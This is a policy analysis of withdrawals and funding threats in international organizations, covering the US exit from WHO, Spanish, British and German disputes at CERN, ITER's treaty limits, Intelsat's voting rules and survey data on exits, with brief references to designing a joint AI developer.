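The United States has twice given notice that it would leave the World Health Organization (WHO). President Biden cancelled the first notice in January 2021, about six months before it would have taken effect. The second notice ran for the full year, and on January 22, 2026, the US government announced that it had left. As at UNESCO, the remaining members responded by shrinking the organization and looking for other funding. But most US contributions to WHO were voluntary, so the United States could stop them immediately without breaching any obligation.

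### The right Congress reserved in 1948

The drafters of WHO's constitution left out a withdrawal clause because they wanted every country to take part in fighting disease. This worried the US Congress, which approved membership in 1948 but reserved the right to leave on one year's notice, provided that the United States met its financial obligations in full for WHO's "current fiscal year". The World Health Assembly, in which all members sit, accepted this unanimously. No other member has such a right, according to Just Security's *Has the U.S. Actually Withdrawn from the World Health Organization?*, a legal analysis from early 2026.

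The chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee explained the payment condition at a hearing in 1947, saying the United States would pay for the year in which it left so that "we do not abruptly upset their financial arrangements".

Members without such a right have also tried to leave. The Soviet Union and six other communist states announced in 1949 and 1950 that they were quitting. WHO refused to accept this and listed them as inactive members. By 1956 they had returned after paying 5% of the dues they had missed, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' Think Global Health.

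### The notice of 2020

President Trump froze US funding for WHO in April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. In a public letter to Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus on May 18, he threatened to make the freeze permanent and reconsider US membership unless WHO committed to major improvements within 30 days. He demanded that WHO show its independence from China, but he did not list reforms that Tedros could carry out. Trump announced on May 29 that he was ending the relationship, 19 days before his deadline. The US gave formal notice of withdrawal in July.

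The day after Trump's letter, WHO's members agreed at the Assembly to call for an independent review of the response to the pandemic. In July, Tedros appointed Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, to lead it. Many other governments had wanted a review, so the American threat was at most one cause, and the review did not change Trump's mind.

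The freeze reduced US payments to WHO. KFF's *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* (2025), a history by a health policy research group, puts US voluntary contributions at $105 million in fiscal year 2020, the lowest in a decade. The country also paid less than its full dues, and for 2020–21 it fell from first to third among WHO's funders. Biden restored relations on his first day in office. The United States then paid off arrears, and its voluntary contributions reached $694 million in 2022.

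An election ended this threat, and WHO did not have to meet Trump's demand. By contrast, Trump announced a US withdrawal from the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail, in 2018 and cancelled it after negotiating lower costs, as von Borzyskowski and Vabulas describe. He had asked the postal union for something specific that its members could grant.

### The notice of 2025

On January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, Trump signed a new order to leave WHO, so no presidential election could interrupt the one-year waiting period. The United States gave notice two days later. The UN Secretary-General, who keeps the official copy of WHO's constitution, recorded in the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025) that the exit would take effect on January 22, 2026, and the US government uses the same date. The Congressional Research Service gives January 1,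 2026, which would be less than a year after the notice.

The United States stopped cooperating with the WHO before its exit date. The US health department, HHS, says the country ended all funding, recalled its staff and contractors from WHO offices, and suspended or ended hundreds of joint activities.

The United States also left without paying its dues for 2024 and 2025. The Biden administration had not paid the 2024 bill by the time it left office. Fletcher (2026), in *Stars and Stripes No Longer Flying at WHO*, puts the debt at $260.6 million, and Michigan Public (2026) puts it at $278 million. Fortune (2026) and Just Security put it at a little over $130 million. The higher figures are more plausible, because WHO's *Assessed contributions* (2025), a paper for its Executive Board, implies a US bill of about $126 million for 2025 alone. Two unpaid years should therefore come to roughly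 $250 million.

The State Department told reporters that the United States would pay nothing before leaving because WHO's failures during the pandemic had already cost Americans too much. The government also denied that the 1948 terms made payment a condition of leaving. Lawrence Gostin, a Georgetown law professor who directs a WHO center on health law, called leaving without paying "unlawful" but saw nothing that would stop the president. Brett Schaefer, who favors using dues as leverage at the UN, said a sovereign country was entitled to leave and called WHO's response "somewhat juvenile", according to Michigan Public.

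### An exit WHO has not accepted

In January 2026 Tedros asked WHO's members which year the "current fiscal year" was and whether the United States had to pay before it could leave. Just Security argues that payment is a binding condition and that the United States therefore remains a member. The wording and the 1947 hearing support that view, although nobody at the time seems to have discussed how to calculate the sum.

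The 34-member Executive Board avoided the question in February. Only Israel commented on the US departure, according to AFP's *WHO assembly to decide on US withdrawal in May* (2026). In May a committee of the Assembly agreed, by consensus and without debate, to suspend the US vote from May 2027 unless the United States paid about $280 million. This implies that the United States is still a member, since a state that had left would have no vote to suspend. Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s* quotes Gian Luca Burci, WHO's former legal counsel, as saying that WHO still considers the United States a member until it pays.

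Members had more trouble with Argentina, which announced its exit in 2025 but had reserved no right to leave. Tedros advised members not to accept the withdrawal. After a day of negotiation, the Assembly took note of Argentina's letter and decided that "no further action at this stage is desirable", according to WHO's *Member States establish joint process to support reforms of global health architecture*. Burci said members were divided over whether Argentina could leave at all.

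Losing a vote is a weak penalty for a country that has stopped attending, and the 1948 condition did not get WHO its money. The unsettled status may make it easier for a later US government to return, since it could resume its seat without reapplying. If WHO offered the same discount it gave the communist states, a debt of $260.6 million would shrink to about $13 million. But other large contributors would then see that they could leave without paying and come back cheaply.

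### The money the 1948 condition did not cover

HHS puts average US dues in recent years at about $111 million a year and average voluntary contributions at about $570 million. The condition Congress set in 1948 covered only the dues, which were less than a fifth of what the United States was giving.

WHO as a whole had also come to depend on voluntary contributions. Dues supplied most of its revenue in its early decades, but voluntary contributions made up 83% in 2024–25, according to KFF. Much of this money is earmarked, so WHO cannot easily move it to cover a gap elsewhere.

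The United States was assessed for 22% of members' dues and provided 15.6% of WHO's total revenue in 2022–23. If dues made up about a sixth of revenue in those years, as they did in 2024–25, the United States provided around 14% of voluntary funding, which was a much larger total than dues.

### Budget and job cuts

In early 2025 WHO cut its proposed core budget for 2026–27 by 21%, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. Some news reports compare the $4.2 billion with the previous budget of $6.8 billion, which makes the cut look much larger. The $6.8 billion also covered emergencies, polio eradication and some special programs. With those included, the new budget is $6.2 billion, down 9%.

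WHO was still $1.7 billion short of funding this smaller budget when members approved the core budget in May 2025, according to eNCA's *WHO restructures, cuts budget after US withdrawal*. In January 2026 the gap was about $1 billion.

In *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票*, the Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) cites internal WHO documents, obtained by Reuters, showing that WHO had 9,401 staff at the start of 2025 and lost 2,371, about a quarter, through layoffs and resignations. WHO also merged 76 headquarters departments into 34. KFF counts almost 3,000 lost positions but gives a lower percentage, 22%, so the sources probably define the workforce differently. KFF places the cuts in the first half of 2025, while Fletcher describes a planned reduction running until June 2026.

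Other governments' cuts to health aid also contributed, but no other donor stopped paying so much so suddenly as the United States did.

### Who paid more

On May 20, 2025, WHO's members raised their dues by 20%. They had agreed in principle in 2022 to rely less on earmarked donations, and had already approved one 20% increase for 2024–25. They aim to cover half the budget from dues by 2030. The reform therefore began before the US exit, but the exit made the second increase more urgent.

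WHO calculated dues as if the United States were still paying 22%, then left that share out of the budget rather than asking other members to cover it. By WHO's figures, the other members' dues rise from about $448 million in 2025 to $537 million in 2026. The extra $90 million a year replaces roughly 70% of the lost US dues, but only about 13% of the lost US dues and voluntary contributions combined.

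China pays more than half of that increase. Its dues rise from $87.6 million to $137.8 million, which makes it the largest assessed contributor. About $27 million of the rise comes from a new UN scale that raised China's share from 15.3% to 20%. The UN adopted that scale in December 2024, before Trump ordered the withdrawal, so China would have owed this part anyway.

China has given less in voluntary contributions. In May 2025 its vice-premier, Liu Guozhong, promised WHO an extra $500 million over five years, or $100 million a year. The United States had been giving an average of roughly $680 million a year. The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026) reported that China's voluntary donations had stayed low in 2025. In October 2026, 17 months after the promise, 林 found no record of a payment.

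WHO had also begun its first "investment round" in 2024, asking donors to commit money several years ahead. By early 2026 it had raised $3.8 billion in pledges toward a goal of $7 billion for 2025–2028. Its funding is now somewhat more predictable, but far smaller than planned.

### What WHO conceded

WHO does not appear to have conceded anything in 2025 to keep the United States. Tedros appealed publicly and privately for it to stay, but the administration gave him little to offer in return. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. described WHO as "beyond repair" in a joint statement published by HHS, and if the administration believed this, it had no reason to name terms for staying.

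Some changes at WHO resemble what the administration wanted. Rubio and Kennedy called WHO a bloated bureaucracy, and it is now smaller, but members had cut it a year before that statement for lack of money. HHS objected that the United States carried a disproportionate share of the cost. China now pays nearly as large a share as the United States was assessed, but that follows from the UN scale and national incomes, and WHO did not lower the US rate.

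The evidence for American influence is stronger for the years when the United States took part. After the pandemic, members revised the International Health Regulations, which set out what countries must do in a health emergency, and negotiated a separate pandemic agreement. US officials were active in both sets of talks under Biden. Trump's order ended US participation and rejected both texts.

In May 2025, the other members adopted the pandemic agreement without the United States, with 124 countries voting in favor and 11 abstaining. The revised regulations came into force in September. Members have still not agreed on the annex that will set out how countries share samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines developed from them, and WHO has announced an extension of those talks. US participation might have made a deal easier or harder to reach.

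In May 2026 the Assembly also began a wider review of how global health organizations divide their work, with proposals due in 2027. Members cited duplication and shrinking budgets as reasons. The review could lead to changes that the United States would like, although the United States will have had little part in designing them.

### The case for leaving and what it cost

The US government based its case for withdrawal mainly on WHO's handling of the pandemic. HHS accused WHO of declaring an emergency too late, praising China despite signs that it was suppressing information, and being slow to accept that the virus spread through the air. It also objected that a WHO report on the origins of COVID-19 had rejected a laboratory leak even though China had withheld data. HHS argued that WHO then failed to adopt reforms that would have protected it from political influence.

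WHO answered that it had quickly shared what it knew and had never recommended lockdowns, mask mandates or vaccine mandates. Tedros called the American reasons "untrue", according to RNZ (2026). Some of WHO's supporters accept part of the criticism. Peter Singer, a former adviser to Tedros, wrote that WHO's decisions on the origins and spread of the virus appeared to have damaged trust, even where the science supported them. He wants WHO staff to challenge the organization's judgments during a crisis. Singer still opposed the US exit. So did Tom Frieden, a former head of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), who said leaving gives the United States "less say and less warning".

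The government's alternative is to deal with countries one at a time. By January 2026 it had signed some 15 health agreements, mostly with African states, worth an estimated $16 billion. That is nearly four times WHO's two-year core budget, so money is not the main obstacle. Gostin, quoted in Fortune, doubted that the United States would reach agreements with more than a couple of dozen countries. He pointed out that many new viruses first appear in China, which seems unlikely to sign an agreement.

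The US has not cut off technical work with WHO as completely as official statements suggest. After Trump ordered the withdrawal, CDC scientists still took part in WHO's 2025 meeting on the composition of the seasonal flu vaccine, and a senior health official said such limited contact might continue. Some US states are seeking their own partnerships with WHO. These arrangements could preserve access to some information, but they do not restore the US role in WHO's decisions.

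That loss of influence will matter in May 2027, when the Assembly chooses Tedros's successor. China has put forward a candidate, the health official Song Li. The United States has accused WHO for years of being too close to China, but its vote will be suspended at that meeting unless it pays its debt first.

The United States may also be giving up its influence in the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), which also serves as WHO's regional office for the Americas. Samantaroy (2026), in *US Proposal To Eliminate PAHO Funding Raises Alarm Over Health Security*, reported in September on a US proposal to end funding for PAHO.

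## Funding pressure on joint technical projects: CERN, ITER and Intelsat

UNESCO and WHO coped with the loss of American money by shrinking. An organization building one large machine cannot shrink as easily, because a half-built machine is useless. A joint AI developer would face a similar problem, and people designing one often look to three organizations through which countries have built expensive technology together. CERN runs a particle physics laboratory near Geneva, ITER is building an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, and Intelsat owned the first global network of communications satellites.

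| | CERN | ITER | Intelsat (1964 terms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest share | Germany, 20.4% in 2026 | Europe, almost half | United States, about 60% |
| Votes | One per member | Unanimity on the largest questions, otherwise weighted by contribution | Weighted by use |
| Form of payment | Cash dues | Mostly parts built at home, some cash | Capital, then charges for use |
| Exit | End of the year after notice | No notice for the first ten years | Three months' notice |

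### CERN's rules

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) bases dues on national income, averaged over three years. Each member has one vote in the Council, which adopts the budget by a two-thirds majority. A member loses its vote when its unpaid dues exceed its total dues for the current year and the year before. Two-thirds of the members can expel a state that does not meet its obligations.

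The convention also discourages sudden exits. The Council can set a minimum period for taking part in a program, and a member cannot withdraw before that period ends. States that join late must help pay for what others have already built.

CERN will collect 1.23 billion Swiss francs from its members for 2026. Germany, Britain and France together pay 48% of that. If Germany stopped paying, the other members would have to pay about 26% more.

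### Spain leaves and returns

Spain joined CERN in the early 1960s and soon asked to pay less. The Council cut its dues by 50% for 1964, 35% for 1965 and 20% for 1966. Spain then asked for a 35% cut from 1967. The finance committee rejected that request, according to CERN's *Spain quits*, but the Council allowed another 20% cut. In the summer of 1968 Spain asked for a 50% cut for five years and said it would otherwise leave at the end of the year. In June 1969 it confirmed its departure, effective December 31, 1968. Under the current convention, Spain would also have owed dues for 1969.

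Spain's share was only 4.2%, so replacing it raised the other members' dues by a little over 4%. They had little reason to grant a large discount that others might then request. Spain said it could not afford a budget that was rising to pay for a new accelerator, according to Physics Today's *Plans for Spain to rejoin CERN* (1982). The Spanish physicist Aguilar-Benitez (2023), in *Fifty Years of the IMFP and HEP in Spain (1973-2023)*, adds that Spain had offered El Escorial as the accelerator's site and was not shortlisted, though he suspects this was a pretext.

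Leaving CERN hurt Spanish physics. Several researchers left the national nuclear research center in Madrid, and some doctoral students at CERN stayed there or went to other laboratories. Spain returned in 1983, after more than a decade outside, and paid 30% of its normal dues at first, rising to 83% over six years. CERN had refused Spain a similar discount in 1968.

Spain fell behind on its dues again in 1992 and 1993, this time while still a member. In June 1994 it agreed to repay 148 million francs with interest, according to CERN (1994). CERN borrowed the money from banks, and Spain guaranteed the loans. CERN could therefore borrow against the debt and make the debtor pay the interest, neither of which the UN can do about US arrears. Even so, the Council cut Spain's dues by an average of 23% over the next five years, citing the country's economic difficulties. Aguilar-Benitez records another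 debt of 137 million francs in 2012 and concludes that his country is "not the most reliable partner".

### Britain's threat and the cost review

Britain was a much larger contributor, and its threat to leave CERN lasted about four years. Britain paid its CERN dues from the same budget that funded most other British science, so researchers in other fields had a reason to want them cut. In June 1985, an inquiry led by the biologist John Kendrew recommended that Britain stay but reduce its subscription by 25% by 1991. Ministers confirmed that figure in Parliament (Hansard, 1985).

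George Walden, the minister responsible, lobbied other members for a "radical review" of CERN. In February 1986 the Council agreed unanimously to an independent study of CERN's spending, led by the French physicist Anatole Abragam. At Britain's request, the study's remit included possible cuts of up to 25% in members' contributions (Hansard, 1986). Meanwhile the British government's science advisers told the education secretary that they "would have no option" but to recommend withdrawal eventually unless Britain's contribution fell substantially (Stevenson, *Funding Crisis Forces Britain Closer to Pulling Out of CERN*).

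Abragam's committee harshly criticized CERN's management but did not find the quick savings Britain wanted. Its interim report in June 1987 urged CERN to cut 500 of its 3,500 staff within two years. Turney points out in *Report Critical of CERN Fails to Identify Savings* that paying people to leave would cost more at first. Britain's advisers, however, wanted the country to spend no more than £30 million a year on CERN.

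In June 1988 the CERN Council approved an early retirement scheme, under which 230 people left, and planned to reduce the staff to 2,950 by the end of 1996. It also agreed on a new formula that would lower Britain's dues, mainly at Italy's expense. Britain wanted the formula to start in 1989 and told Parliament that it would not announce a decision on membership until there was progress on the date. The Council kept to 1990, and in December Britain said it would stay anyway. Physics Today reported that the Council had also refused to move some employees onto local social security, which CERN's managers strongly opposed.

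CERN therefore cut several hundred jobs and shifted part of Britain's bill to other members, but it did not accept a 25% budget cut. The savings also left Britain far from its target. Its subscription for 1994–95 was £60.5 million (Hansard 1994), although inflation and exchange rates explain part of the difference.

Britain's threat to leave CERN may have been less serious than it looked. Christopher Llewellyn Smith, a physicist who advised both inquiries, recalls in an interview, *Christopher Llewellyn Smith* (Riordan, 2010), that Margaret Thatcher overruled ministers who thought membership was a waste of money. He places her decision before the Abragam review, which Britain made a condition of staying. If he remembers the order correctly, the other members spent nearly three years responding to a threat that she had already decided not to carry out.

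### Germany and the Large Hadron Collider

CERN made larger concessions in the 1990s, when it needed its members to approve the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 2.6-billion-franc accelerator. In June 1994, 17 of the 19 members voted for it. Germany and Britain withheld approval because they wanted extra money from France and Switzerland, CERN's host countries, as a minister explained in Hansard.

The Council approved the LHC in December, and CERN's announcement shows what the two holdouts had gained. France and Switzerland promised voluntary contributions. Members' dues would not rise with inflation for three years, and Germany's share would stay at 22.5% until the end of 1998. Under a new "double majority" rule, decisions on the annual budget needed the support of a majority of members that together paid 70% of it. Germany and Britain together paid about 36%, so they could block a budget jointly,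 but neither could do so alone.

Germany could block a CERN budget, but it wanted a smaller one, and in August 1996 it announced that it needed to reduce its contribution. The other members refused to give it another special rate, because it already had one to reflect the cost of reunification, and said that any cut should apply to everyone. Germany then threatened to leave CERN and rejoin on different terms, according to Physics Today's *CERN Council Decides to Build LHC Now—and Pay for It Later* (1997). Britain and a few other members also wanted steep cuts.

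Llewellyn Smith, by then CERN's director general, thought outvoting Germany and Britain would not have produced a stable solution, because they paid more than a third of the budget. If both had left, the other members would have had to pay over 50% more. The timing also strengthened Germany's position. The United States, Japan and other non-members were about to commit money to the LHC, and a British delegate said that settling the budget dispute was crucial to getting them to take part.

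In December 1996 the Council cut every member's dues below the 1994 plan, by 7.5% for 1997, 8.5% for the next three years and 9.3% after that (CERN, 1996). Applying the cut to every member stopped Germany from shifting its costs onto the others, but it meant that a 7.5% cut on a budget of 938 million francs cost CERN about 70 million francs while saving Germany about 16 million.

The Council protected the LHC and took the money from elsewhere. Staff lost 2.5% of their pay in exchange for extra leave. CERN closed two working facilities, including one that had just produced antihydrogen, and spread its payments for the LHC over three more years, borrowing from banks where necessary. This plan left no reserve for unexpected costs.

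A German official said afterward, "We never wanted to leave CERN, but only to change our status." The outside option principle predicts that a threat to leave should win nothing if the member does not want to leave. But the other members could not be sure of Germany's intentions at the time, and Germany did need to cut spending. Germany might also have stayed but lost patience or paid late, which would have damaged the project.

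Members can also put pressure on CERN without breaching any obligation, by declining to pay for its next machine. In 2024 Germany's research ministry called the proposed 90-kilometer collider "not affordable", according to Research Professional News' *Cern can't brush off German objections to flagship project* (2024). In May 2026 the CERN Council told managers to seek political support and funding for the collider so that members could decide on it by 2028, according to Nikhef's *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028* (2026).

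### ITER before the treaty

The United States, Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union began designing ITER together in 1988, and Russia later took the Soviet Union's place. The design they completed in 1998 would have cost about $10 billion, and all four governments balked at the price. Congress told the Energy Department to pull out, and the United States had left by the end of 1999. The other three continued with a smaller reactor at about half the cost. The United States announced its return in January 2003, shortly before China and South Korea joined.

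The cheaper ITER design made it easier for the United States to return, but it is weak evidence that leaving works as leverage, because the partners had already started looking for savings for their own reasons before the United States left. The three remaining members were able to continue without it, partly because they were still designing the reactor and had no half-finished one to pay for.

### Payment in kind and the limits on leaving

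The seven members signed a treaty in 2006 that made leaving ITER much harder. Europe pays almost half the construction costs and the other six pay about 9% each. Most of this is paid in kind, meaning that members supply parts, equipment or staff instead of money. The members divide the reactor into packages of work and agree on a value for each. A member's agency then orders its parts, usually from companies at home, and ships them to France. The member gets credit only for the agreed value, even if the parts cost more, so it bears its own cost overruns.

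The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006) requires unanimity on the total budget and on any change to the cost shares, so the other members cannot formally reassign a defaulting member's share without its consent. On many other matters, members try to reach consensus and, if they fail, hold a vote weighted to reflect their contributions.

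Under Article 26 of the ITER agreement, no member could give notice of withdrawal until October 2017, ten years after the agreement took effect. Europe, as host, cannot withdraw at all. A member that leaves still owes its full contribution to construction costs.

President Bush asked for $160 million for ITER in 2008. In December 2007, two months after the ITER treaty took effect, Congress provided $10.7 million for research and nothing for the US contribution. It also barred the Energy Department from making up the difference with money from other fusion programs. The department told ITER that it would defer its cash payment and not start ordering the parts that took longest to make. It kept its seat on the ITER Council and its staff in France, according to a letter reproduced in *USDOE Reacts to ITER Funding Cuts* (2008).

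The US money for ITER had disappeared in a crowded year-end spending bill, and Congress was not demanding anything from the project. Lamar Alexander, a Republican senator from Tennessee, called this an "embarrassing mistake" and warned that the United States might have to pay a $750 million penalty, according to AIP's *Senator Alexander Warns of $750 Million ITER Default* (2008). He also said that American companies would build 80% of the US hardware. In February 2009, House and Senate negotiators agreed to provide $124 million, according to *U.S. Set to Receive ITER Funding* (2009).

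Something similar happened a decade later, when the United States cut its 2017 contribution to ITER from a planned $105 million to $50 million. It intended to pay only $63 million in 2018, but Congress raised that to $122 million. ITER's director general said the increase would prevent delays, according to Digital Journal's *U.S. budget bill doubles funding for ITER nuclear fusion project*. The ten-year ban on giving notice of withdrawal had expired by then, so it cannot explain the increase.

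The treaty therefore helped keep the United States in ITER, but it did not ensure that American funding arrived on time. Payment in kind probably helped restore the funding, because it gave American companies and their senators a reason to oppose withholding it. In the bargaining model, payment in kind reduces a contributor's gain from withholding, since some of the withheld money would have gone to its own industry.

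It also makes the other members more dependent on each contributor. If a member that owes 9% of a cash budget stops paying, the others can cover the gap by paying about 10% more. If a member fails to deliver a magnet that nobody else has ordered, the whole reactor may be delayed. A member with a modest share can therefore have as much leverage as a large contributor.

### Intelsat's votes and income

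Intelsat began in 1964 with a much more dominant member, the United States, which led in satellite technology and could have built a global network alone. It wanted partners mainly to win over developing countries during the Cold War, though even a US-built network would have needed foreign governments to build or allow ground stations. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realized they lacked the technology, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). They instead negotiated for the best terms they could get.

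Ownership and votes depended on each member's expected use of the system, which Intelsat estimated from international telephone traffic. This gave the United States about 60% of the votes, and the rules guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5%. Important decisions also needed the support of other members with 12.5% of the votes, which required some European backing. If members could not agree within 60 days on matters such as the budget or launches, the requirement fell to 8.5%, the combined share of Canada, Japan and Australia, so the Europeans could delay such decisions but not block them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

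COMSAT, a private American company created by Congress, managed Intelsat's network. The other members accepted this because the United States had promised to renegotiate the terms within a few years. The new agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the US vote at 40%, regardless of how much it used the system, and moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself by 1979. They also allowed members to set up separate regional networks. The United States, the largest contributor, gave up control on a schedule, without anyone withholding money or leaving. It had expected to lose influence, and by then Intelsat had achieved much of what it wanted.

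Intelsat's finances gave members little reason to withhold money. Members invested capital, paid for the satellite capacity they used and received a return on their investment. A member that stopped paying would have risked losing both its service and its return, and a member that used the network less could expect a smaller vote. Parliaments did not have to approve new dues each year for an organization whose benefits voters might not notice. Forethought's history, which focuses on the early years, describes no case of a member withholding money to force a change.

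But Intelsat's income was secure only while its customers had no alternative. It had a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade, but began to face competition from domestic satellites in the 1970s, regional networks in the 1980s and fiber-optic cables in the 1990s. Competition in rich countries forced it to lower its prices, and because it had to charge all countries the same rates, prices fell in poor countries too. The rich members lost interest, especially after the Cold War ended, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001. Its own revenue had protected it from annual budget fights, but a large member could still switch to a competitor.

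### What a departing member could take with it

Leaving CERN or ITER would not have put a member ahead of the others. CERN's convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results, so Spanish physicists could still read them after Spain left at the end of 1968. ITER's members share the knowledge it produces on equal terms, and commercial fusion power was still decades away when the United States left. A government that quit either project saved money but lost influence, contracts and a place for its scientists.

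Intelsat resembles an AI developer more closely because its technology had commercial and strategic value. Members had free access to its inventions and technical data. In 1964 the Europeans could not build a rival, but by the 1980s their regional network, Eutelsat, was competing with Intelsat. Much of that progress may have come from Europe's own space programs, but access to Intelsat's technology could have helped. If so, the joint project gradually gave its members better alternatives to membership.

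Even then, a separate satellite network did not allow any member to dominate the others, and armed forces ran their own systems. A member of a joint AI developer might learn enough to build a more capable system alone, and it would have the most reason to leave when the project was succeeding. Neither Germany in 1996 nor the US Congress in 2007 had that incentive to leave. Their disputes were about money, and the other members could reasonably expect either country to lose by leaving.

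## What statistics and surveys show about threats and exits

The disputes above are well known partly because they were large and bitter, so they may not be typical. Researchers have counted exits across hundreds of organizations. Their figures are good evidence of how rare exits are and how often organizations survive them, but weaker evidence of whether pressure works.

### How often states leave and return

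Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas searched news reports and archives for exits from 534 international organizations and found 488 between 1914 and 2022. Of these, 387 were withdrawals and 101 were suspensions, in which the other members removed a state, usually after a coup or another retreat from democracy.

Countries withdraw from international organizations between three and four times a year on average worldwide. Only 90 of the organizations had ever lost a member this way, according to Good Authority's *Good to know exiting an international organization*, and withdrawals have not become more common in the past 10 to 15 years. The United States has left more often than any other country since 1945, so the American cases involve a member unusually prone to leaving.

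States are more likely to leave an international organization when their preferences have moved away from those of the other members, or when they are losing power. A declining state can expect to bargain from a weaker position later, so it has a reason to press its demands now. Populist governments complain more about international organizations but do not leave them at a higher rate.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that two-thirds of withdrawals were attempts to negotiate change. Some of the others were simply about money. Canada left three organizations after an austerity budget in the early 2010s. The Seychelles left the Southern African Development Community in 2003 because it could not justify dues of $550,000 a year, and rejoined when its finances improved.

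About half of the states that withdraw from an international organization later return to it, although *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas 2024) puts the figure at 40%. That study used data ending in 2014, when recent leavers had had less time to return, but this probably explains only part of the gap. Forty percent of its 334 withdrawals is about 134 returns, while half of the 387 withdrawals behind the higher figure is about 194. Time alone could explain the difference only if some 60 states had returned in eight years, after about 134 had done so in the previous century. The researchers may also have found returns they had missed or changed what they counted.

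### Whether stronger organizations lose more members

An organization with more authority can impose decisions on members that voted against them, which might drive those members out. But states also invest more in building such an organization and have more trouble replacing it, which might keep them in. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild found more withdrawals from organizations with more authority, but that later work found no relationship. In their own tests, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found no systematic link either.

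This is consistent with the finding that founders include exit clauses more often where members can be outvoted. States may insist on a right to leave and then rarely use it, perhaps because the other members avoid provoking them.

### Threats that states do not carry out

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that, by some calculations, states do not carry out about 90% of their threats to leave. That figure includes bluffs and threats that a new government dropped. It also includes threats that succeeded, because a state that gets what it wants has no reason to leave, so the figure is not a failure rate.

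A threat may also be only a line in a speech, so the figure is a poor guide to what a state will do after giving formal notice. The United States has given seven withdrawal notices in total to UNESCO, WHO, the International Labour Organization (ILO) and the Universal Postal Union, and has cancelled only two. Other members therefore have good reason to take an American notice seriously, although seven notices from one country are not a representative sample.

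Regional organizations may also face a higher risk than the 90% figure suggests. Panke, Grundsfeld and Tverskoi (2025) count more than 120 threats to leave such organizations since 1945, and more than 50 exits. Tverskoi puts the number of organizations at 73. If states had carried out only a tenth of those threats, about 12 of the exits would have followed a threat, and the rest would have happened without a recorded one. This is possible, since some states may have threatened to leave privately, but the two research teams may also have defined a threat differently.

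### When threats win reform

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas studied this question in a 2023 article, *When Do Withdrawal Threats Achieve Reform in Intergovernmental Organizations?* In later work they conclude from it that the conditions under which a threat brings change are "quite nuanced" and that important states do not always get what they want. Some states also cannot make a credible threat because they would lose too much by leaving. States presumably threaten more often when they expect to win, so even an accurate success rate would not show what an ordinary member could gain by threatening to leave.

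The clearest success was the US threat to leave the Universal Postal Union. The union's rules gave Chinese exporters heavily discounted rates for sending packages abroad. Supporters of a change complained that some foreign sellers paid less to ship a package to New York than American manufacturers paid to ship one there from Los Angeles. In 2018 the Trump administration gave notice that the United States would leave and demanded the right to set its own rates for delivering foreign mail. In September 2019, before the withdrawal took effect, the United States won new rates and stayed.

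Leaving would have hurt the United States too. BusinessMirror reported that the US Postal Service would have lost access to the legal and technical framework for international mail. But other countries also needed their mail to reach American addresses, and they could meet the US demand by changing a pricing rule. The demand was aimed almost entirely at China, so most of the other 190 or so members had less reason to resist than if the United States had asked them all to pay higher dues.

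The Heritage Foundation's *A U.S. Victory at the Universal Postal Union* presents the outcome as proof that threatening to leave or withhold money can work when the United States makes specific demands. It concedes that American influence suffers when an administration proposes funding cuts without tying them to policy goals. This distinction fits the contrast between the Helms-Biden law, which tied a payment to each group of reforms, and the 2025 withdrawal from WHO, which set no terms for staying.

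Trump's 2018 threat to leave NATO is weaker evidence. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas note that other members then moved faster toward spending 2% of national income on defense, but the members had already agreed to that target in 2014, and Russia gave them another reason to meet it.

The United States was satisfied with the ILO, which sets labor standards, only after leaving it. The Ford administration gave notice in 1975, complaining that the organization had become too political. President Carter, from the other party, let the withdrawal take effect in 1977 and rejoined in 1980 after deciding that the ILO had improved. A change of president kept the United States in WHO in 2021, but the ILO case shows that it does not always stop a withdrawal. The complaint was also much harder to settle than a dispute over postal rates, because members could disagree about whether the ILO had become less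 political.

In case studies of regional organizations, Panke and colleagues find that members often respond to threats and exits by strengthening their institutions. The outcome depends on how much trouble the threat causes, how power and preferences are distributed among the members, and whether outside events create an opening for change. The threatening state may have wanted a weaker organization, so a reform that follows a threat is not always a concession.

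### Whether organizations die after a member leaves

The 2024 survival study by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas covers 532 organizations from 1909 to 2014. Of these, 136 died, meaning they fell below three members, dissolved their secretariat, or held no full meeting for ten years. Organizations that merged or had a successor do not count as dead.

The study uses a Cox model, a standard method in medicine for estimating what raises or lowers the risk of death over time:

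h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βx)

Here h(t) is an organization's risk of dying at age t if it has survived until then, and h₀(t) is the ordinary risk at that age. In the simplest version, x is 1 if a member announced its withdrawal in the previous year and 0 otherwise. The model estimates the coefficient β, and such an announcement multiplies the risk by e^β. A coefficient of 0 means no effect, because e⁰ is 1.

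The model also controls for each organization's size, region, field and membership rules, and for the two world wars. Missing data on these variables reduces the sample to 485 organizations. The ranges below are based on the study's standard errors.

| Exit announced in the previous year | Coefficient | Risk of death compared with no such exit | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any member | 0.455 | 1.6 times | 0.4 to 6.4 times |
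| Each additional member leaving | 0.264 | 1.3 times | 0.7 to 2.5 times |
| A founding member | 1.664 | 5.3 times | 1.4 to 20 times |
| An economically powerful member | −36.989 | Not measurable | – |

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found no clear effect of a typical withdrawal on an international organization's risk of death. They conclude that withdrawal does not raise the risk, but their estimates are too imprecise to establish this, as they are consistent with anything from a fall of more than half to a sixfold rise.

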